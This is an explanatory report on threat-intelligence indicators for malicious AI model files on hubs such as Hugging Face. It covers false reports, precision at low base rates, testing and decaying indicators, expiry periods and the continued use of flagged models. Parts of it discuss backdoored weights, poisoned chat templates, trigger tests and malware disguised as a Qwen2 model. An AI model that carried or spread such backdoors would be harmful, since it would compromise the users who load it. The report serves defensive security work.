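A public database that accepts reports from anyone can also receive false ones. An attacker could report the hash of a popular, harmless model as malicious, and every company that automatically blocks listed hashes would lose access to it. A false report could also list the tensor hashes of a popular base model, which would block many harmless fine-tunes. An analyst in a hurry could include those hashes by mistake.

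Recipients can catch most mistaken indicators by comparing new ones with known good files before they block anything. A person should review any hash that matches a signed release from the model's developer, because either the report is wrong or the developer has shipped a malicious model. An indicator should require more evidence the more it would block. A hash that appears in one repository can probably go straight onto the blocklist, while one that appears in 20,000 should wait until a second organisation has examined the file.

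STIX can record who wrote an indicator, and its opinion object lets others state how far they agree. Neither helps much if the attacker controls several accounts, and the hundreds of apparently fake likes on the false Privacy Filter suggest that this is easy to arrange. A sharing group that knows its members is less vulnerable to fake accounts, but it will receive reports of fewer attacks than an open database.

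### Warning people who already have the file

Removing a malicious model from a hub doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Hugging Face lets people download most public models without logging in, so it has no account to notify for anonymous downloads. Its server logs may hold IP addresses, but these often identify only a company's network or a cloud provider. Some publishers require users to log in and share their contact details before downloading a model, which gives the publisher a list of people to warn. An attacker who wants many victims is unlikely to require this or to warn the people who downloaded the model.

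Conversions add to the problem because someone who downloaded a quantised copy from another account, or from Ollama, may never have visited the page where the hub would display a notice.

The NIST workshop report stresses detailed inventories of deployed models, data sources and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov. Companies can also protect themselves by recording the repository, commit, date and machine for each download, along with the SHA-256 hash of every file. A company with 500 models of 20 files each would have 10,000 hashes, which take up 320 kB. A laptop could compare them with a new list of indicators in well under a second. If the company keeps these records after it deletes a model, it can still find out which machine loaded the file and which passwords to replace.

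## Testing, scoring and retiring indicators

A company that keeps the hashes of its models can compare them with a new list of indicators almost instantly, but it still has to decide whether to delete a matching file, ask an analyst to look at it, or do nothing. The choice depends on how often a match is wrong, which depends on how rare malicious files are.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

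Precision is the share of an indicator's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious artifacts that it catches. The base rate is the share of all artifacts that are malicious. With base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless artifacts that the indicator flags),

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Düzgün's November scan of Hugging Face found five malicious repositories among the 226,310 that held GGUF files, a realistic base rate of about one in 45,000. The table assumes an indicator that catches all five.

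| False-alarm rate | Harmless repositories flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 69% |

To reach 90% precision, the indicator would have to flag no more than about one harmless repository in 400,000. The scan may have missed some malicious repositories, which would make these figures too pessimistic. If there were 15 malicious repositories and the indicator caught them all, precision at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would be 40% instead of 18%.

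An indicator with 2% precision can still be useful. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of the 231 alerts would finish in about a week and find the five malicious repositories. But a hub that automatically blocked every match would also block 226 harmless repositories.

The same indicator is much more reliable when there are already signs of an attack. Suppose someone has stolen passwords from a laptop, and an analyst suspects that one of the 20 model files on it is responsible. The base rate is now 5%, and an indicator with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a precision of 98%.

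Requiring two signs also reduces false positives. If one check flags 0.1% of harmless repositories and another flags 1%, both should flag only 0.001%, assuming their errors are independent. They may not be, since one badly written conversion tool could leave extra bytes in a file and also produce an odd template. Requiring both signs lowers recall. If each check catches 90% of malicious files, only 81% may fail both.

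### Testing an indicator before relying on it

There seems to be no standard way to test indicators for malicious models. A sensible procedure would have six steps:

1. Write down exactly what counts as a match, including the file, the field, the threshold and the software version.
2. Collect malicious artifacts that somebody has confirmed by reading the code or running the model, and group them by attacker.
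3. Collect a random sample of harmless artifacts, and a separate set of harmless ones that resemble the malicious ones.
4. Rename, re-save, convert, quantise and fine-tune the malicious artifacts, and record which copies still match.
5. Ask another team to repeat the test with its own software and samples.
6. Record the results, the date and a confidence score with the reasons for it.

The labels in step 2 should not come from existing threat feeds. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media. Only 227 of its 4,914 phishing addresses also appeared in PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites. The other 95% could have been new discoveries or mistakes, so the researchers checked a sample by hand.

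Grouping by attacker prevents copies from inflating the results. Three of the five repositories in the November scan held the same file, so a rule that matched all five would have matched only three different files. A rule that catches 37% of malicious files would match all three about one time in 20.

The random sample in step 3 has to be large. If an indicator raises no false alarms on n harmless repositories, we can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless repositories. This is feasible for checks that read only the start of a file. Splunk's template scanner needed about ten seconds per repository, so scanning 30,000 would take about three and a half days.

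Researchers have already found examples of harmless look-alikes. JFrog (2025) describes a test file called `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl`, which scanners on Hugging Face marked as unsafe because it used `getattr`. Splunk found that a well-known group of converters gives its CursorCore models a template for the start of the response. A rule written after the Mir2k attack might flag any template that controls how a reply begins, and it would flag these models too. Results on look-alikes belong in a separate column, because they show where a rule fails but not how often it would fail across a whole hub.

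The malicious set also needs difficult cases. JFrog found a model, `zpbrent/transfo-xl`, that contained no harmful commands but used a function from the transformers library to download and load a second model that did. Hugging Face showed the first model as safe. A test set containing only files that call `os.system` would not reveal this gap.

Two feeds that list the same hash may have copied it from one blog post, in which case they count as a single confirmation for step 5. The second team should obtain the file and reach its own verdict.

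*Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues, 2019) lists a confidence scale that can be used for step 6. It runs from 100 for "completely confident" through 75, 50 and 25 to 0. A file hash deserves a score close to 100 if two teams have read the file's malicious code. A backdoor test that one team has tried on one model might deserve 50, and a weight fingerprint that shows only a shared ancestor probably deserves 25 or less.

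### What threat feeds leave out

Few companies can test every indicator themselves, so most rely on feeds from security firms or public projects. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared two leading paid feeds, which they could access because one of them was an intern at a customer. High-end paid feeds cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

For the 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, the two feeds shared on average 2.8% of IP addresses, 4.0% of domains and 2.5% of file hashes. When an indicator appeared in both, the slower vendor listed it on average more than a month after the other, though this figure comes from only 44 indicators. Fewer than 1% of the paid indicators also appeared in any of four free feeds.

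Those 44 indicators made up 13% of one feed and 1.3% of the other over the same five months, so the feeds held about 340 and 3,400 indicators. If both vendors had drawn at random from the same pool, this overlap would imply a pool of about 26,000, with the two feeds together covering 14% of it. But each vendor sees mostly its own customers' networks, so the real pool may be much smaller. Even so, a customer of either service probably misses most of what these groups do.

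*Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) also reports significant limits in coverage and accuracy across a broad range of public and commercial feeds. However, *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) found that research published openly by large security firms added 29.6 percentage points of coverage to a set of free sources. It did not test paid feeds, but treats the low overlap that Bouwman and colleagues found as a sign that such feeds would add little. Low overlap seems to suggest the opposite, since two feeds with few indicators in common give a customer mostly different information, though the extra indicators may never match anything.

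Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals, who cared more about their analysts' time than about coverage. They preferred small, selective feeds because these raised fewer false alarms. That preference is understandable at the base rates above, but a small feed may also miss more attacks.

Indicators also arrive in stages. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the addresses and domains that 16 providers linked to six serious software flaws. For each flaw, the first indicators appeared 2 to 30 days after it became public. A company that loaded only the first batch for a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit would have had 44% of the 149 addresses that the providers eventually listed. Five days later, the providers had listed 98% of them.

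Nobody appears to have made the same comparisons for feeds about malicious models. Scanners disagree widely about which models are malicious, so the overlap may be low there too.

### Sightings and allow-lists

Once an indicator is in use, reports from other organisations can raise or lower confidence in it. In MISP, a member can report a sighting of an indicator, mark it as a false alarm or give it an expiry date, and the platform shares these reports with other members.

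A lack of sightings is weak evidence that an indicator is wrong. Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, studied the records of a company with more than 300,000 employees. The company saw only 5,789 of about 14 million indicators, or one in 2,400. The rest could still have accurately described attacks on other organizations.

The number of sightings can also mislead. The indicators that the company saw had an average of 154 sightings each, but these fell on fewer than three different days. One forgotten copy of a malicious model in an archive could produce a new sighting every night when the scanner runs. It is better to count the organisations that saw the file, and to record whether they downloaded it, loaded it or only found it on a disk. Researchers who download a file to study it should label their sightings accordingly.

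Some pickle scanners already use allow-lists of functions, but an allow-list for AI artifacts could also include ordinary domains and the tensor hashes of popular base models. A tool that automatically extracts addresses from a report on `js-logger-pack` could easily put `huggingface.co` on a blocklist. The allow-list should prevent that while still letting a company block the attacker's repository.

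Allow-listing suits templates well because so many models share them. A hub could allow-list the roughly 50 templates that Splunk reviewed and have people read only the new ones. Entries should be exact hashes rather than names or approximate matches, because a poisoned template may differ from a good one by a few lines. The hub must also be able to withdraw an entry if someone later finds a problem with it.

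### Scores that fall with time

Indicators can become wrong as well as useless, for example when an attacker's old address is reassigned to someone harmless. Kodituwakku and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of respondents were dissatisfied with how expired indicators were removed.

MISP's answer is a score that declines with age. Mokaddem and colleagues define it as

$$\text{score} = \text{base score} \times \left(1 - \left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{1/\delta}\right)$$

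Here t is the time since the last sighting, τ is the indicator's lifetime and δ sets how quickly the score falls at first. The base score combines ratings for factors such as the source's reliability. In an example from MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019), a source rated 100 and a phishing tag rated 75, weighted equally, give a base score of 87.5. A new sighting resets the score to its base value, and a user can filter out expired indicators.

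Mokaddem and colleagues give an IP address a base score of 80 and a lifetime of seven days, and want the score to halve after two. With their stated δ of 0.55, the formula instead gives about 72 after two days. They seem to have reported 1/δ by mistake, since a δ of 1.8 gives the intended result. Their file hash example, with a lifetime of 60 days and a δ of 0.3, does produce the slow decline they describe.

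| Days since last sighting | IP address (lifetime 7 days, δ = 1.8) | File hash (lifetime 60 days, δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 14 | 80 |
| 30 | 0 | 72 |
| 50 | 0 | 36 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

They also simulated the model on phishing addresses, with a lifetime of five days. Nearly 60% of the removals were correct and 40% came too early. Their calculation of δ for this test contains the same mix-up. If the simulation used the published value, the scores fell faster than intended, which may explain some of the early removals.

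Using one lifetime for all hashes or all domains doesn't fit the evidence well. SANS Institute's *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (2025) compares indicators from three state-linked hacking groups. Domains used by the Russian group APT29 had a median lifetime of 40 days, while domains used by the Chinese group APT10 lasted 591 days on average. APT10's file hashes lasted 3,140 days, more than eight years. The study excluded IP addresses because they changed too quickly.

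The Pyramid of Pain ranks indicators by how easily an attacker can change them. SANS Institute presents the long life of hashes as evidence against the pyramid, but how long old files circulate doesn't show how hard hashes are to change. The study measured a hash's lifetime from its first to its last submission to VirusTotal. Researchers submit old malware too, so a submission in 2025 doesn't show that an attacker was still using the file.

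Tostes and colleagues instead choose the lifetime with the lowest total cost. They add the cost of monitoring each indicator for a day to the cost of each sighting that the company misses because it has already dropped the indicator. In their data, monitoring was not worthwhile if a miss cost less than 2,152 times as much as a day's monitoring. If a miss cost 10,000 times as much, the best lifetime was 248 days. Above 10.5 million times, the company should never drop an indicator.

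These thresholds come from one company's traffic and won't transfer exactly to models, but they suggest that hashes of malicious models should never expire. If missing a malicious model costs $10,000 and checking one more hash costs a hundredth of a cent a day, the ratio of the two costs is 100 million, and MISP's example hash lifetime of 60 days would be far too short.

### How long AI indicators should last

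One record may need several expiry dates. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* lists a repository, a control server on Amazon's cloud, and a 10 kB weights file in an old PyTorch format. The server's address should expire first. Hugging Face has removed the repository, so blocking its name won't prevent new downloads, but defenders can still use the name to find machines that downloaded the model earlier. A 10 kB weights file will remain suspicious in any repository presented as a full Qwen2 model.

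Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* recommends keeping an IP address for a couple of weeks after the last sighting and a domain for perhaps a little longer. The other entries in this table are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured how long indicators for AI artifacts stay useful.

| Indicator | When to stop acting on it automatically | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IP address of a control server | About two weeks after the last sighting | Somebody else may get the address |
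| Domain | A few weeks after the last sighting, longer for slow-moving groups | The attacker may drop it and a new owner may register it |
| Repository name | When the hub has removed it | Attackers can easily choose another |
| Marker strings in a YARA rule | After a review every few months | Attackers can read published rules |
| Bytes after the last tensor | If the GGUF format gives them a legitimate use | No current loader needs them |
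| Threshold for a weight fingerprint | After a retest when new model families appear | New harmless models may cross the threshold |
| Trigger test | Never for the original file, with a retest for each descendant | Fine-tuning can weaken the trigger |
| Hash of a malicious file | Never, unless the finding was wrong | The contents behind a hash can't change |

Defenders should keep expired indicators for searching old logs. An address that an attacker used only in March is a poor reason to block traffic in December, but a connection to it in March still matters. In STIX, an analyst can give an expired indicator an end date and use a separate field to revoke one that was a mistake. Recipients of a revoked indicator should undo any blocks based on it.

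### Flagged models that people still use

Publishing an accurate indicator doesn't stop people from using the artifact. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen and colleagues measured how widely developers use models that a public database had already flagged. They took 16,977 model names from Protect AI's Insights DB in January 2026 and searched GitHub for files containing those exact names. They also looked for software packages from the same projects, models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and Hugging Face Spaces that mentioned them.

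| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Bases for other models | 136 | 419 fine-tuned derivatives, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 Spaces |

Some of this use is harmless. The model with the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. The most referenced model outside testing is a sentiment classifier that appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Developers have fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which have switched to safetensors.

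Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, to see how developers use the models. They turned each program into a graph of its operations and data, and searched for structures that recurred around a flagged model's name. In the four main patterns, developers passed the name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or made loading depend on a practical condition, such as whether a copy was already on disk. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin.

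This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but the search kept only the 50 most frequent structures for each software framework, so it would probably miss a check that only three projects had written. It would probably also miss a check in a separate script that approves models before any program loads them.

The researchers also examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to the reported problem. In 553 of them, the loading method would allow the problem to occur, for example because the code called PyTorch's loader without the weights-only setting. That setting has been the default since PyTorch 2.6, so some of this code would be safe with an up-to-date version. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a reference in code doesn't prove that anyone ran the code or that an attack took place.

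### What a flag proves

Protect AI's database relies on automatic scans, and Nguyen and colleagues call the models in it vulnerable rather than malicious. Most entries are probably risk flags, not evidence of an attack. The database includes YOLO11, the most widely reused base model in the study, with 100 direct derivatives.

JFrog examined every model that Hugging Face's pickle scanning marked as unsafe in early 2025 and judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms. JFrog was promoting a rival scanner, which gave it a reason to look for errors. The figure also covers a different set of flags from those on the 16,977 models. If the same rate applied to those models, fewer than 700 would be dangerous, but nobody has checked them individually.

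A flag on a base model is even weaker evidence about its derivatives. A dangerous pickle file affects a derivative only if that derivative also ships or loads the file, whereas a backdoor in the weights may carry over. None of the 289 flagged models in the code analysis had a reported backdoor, so the study provides almost no evidence about how backdoored models spread.

### Why warnings don't reach users

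A flag appears on the model's page, but a program that loads the model by name never displays that page. Tools such as `pip-audit` and GitHub's Dependabot warn developers about packages with known problems, but Nguyen and colleagues found no comparable mechanism for models.

Publicity about a confirmed attack doesn't stop downloads at once. According to Faisal, total downloads of the five malicious GGUF repositories rose from 2,428 to 2,807 by the day after Düzgün published the findings. Researchers probably made some of the 379 extra downloads, and programs that automatically copy new models may have made others.

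Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting warnings into the functions that download models. Many frameworks use the same few Hugging Face functions, so one change would reach a large share of developers. The warnings would work only if they were usually right. JFrog found more than 28,000 models marked as suspicious on Hugging Face, including a legitimate model with 3 million downloads a month, and argues that users learn to ignore the label. The download function should therefore refuse only files whose hashes match those of confirmed malicious files, and log weaker flags for the security team to review.
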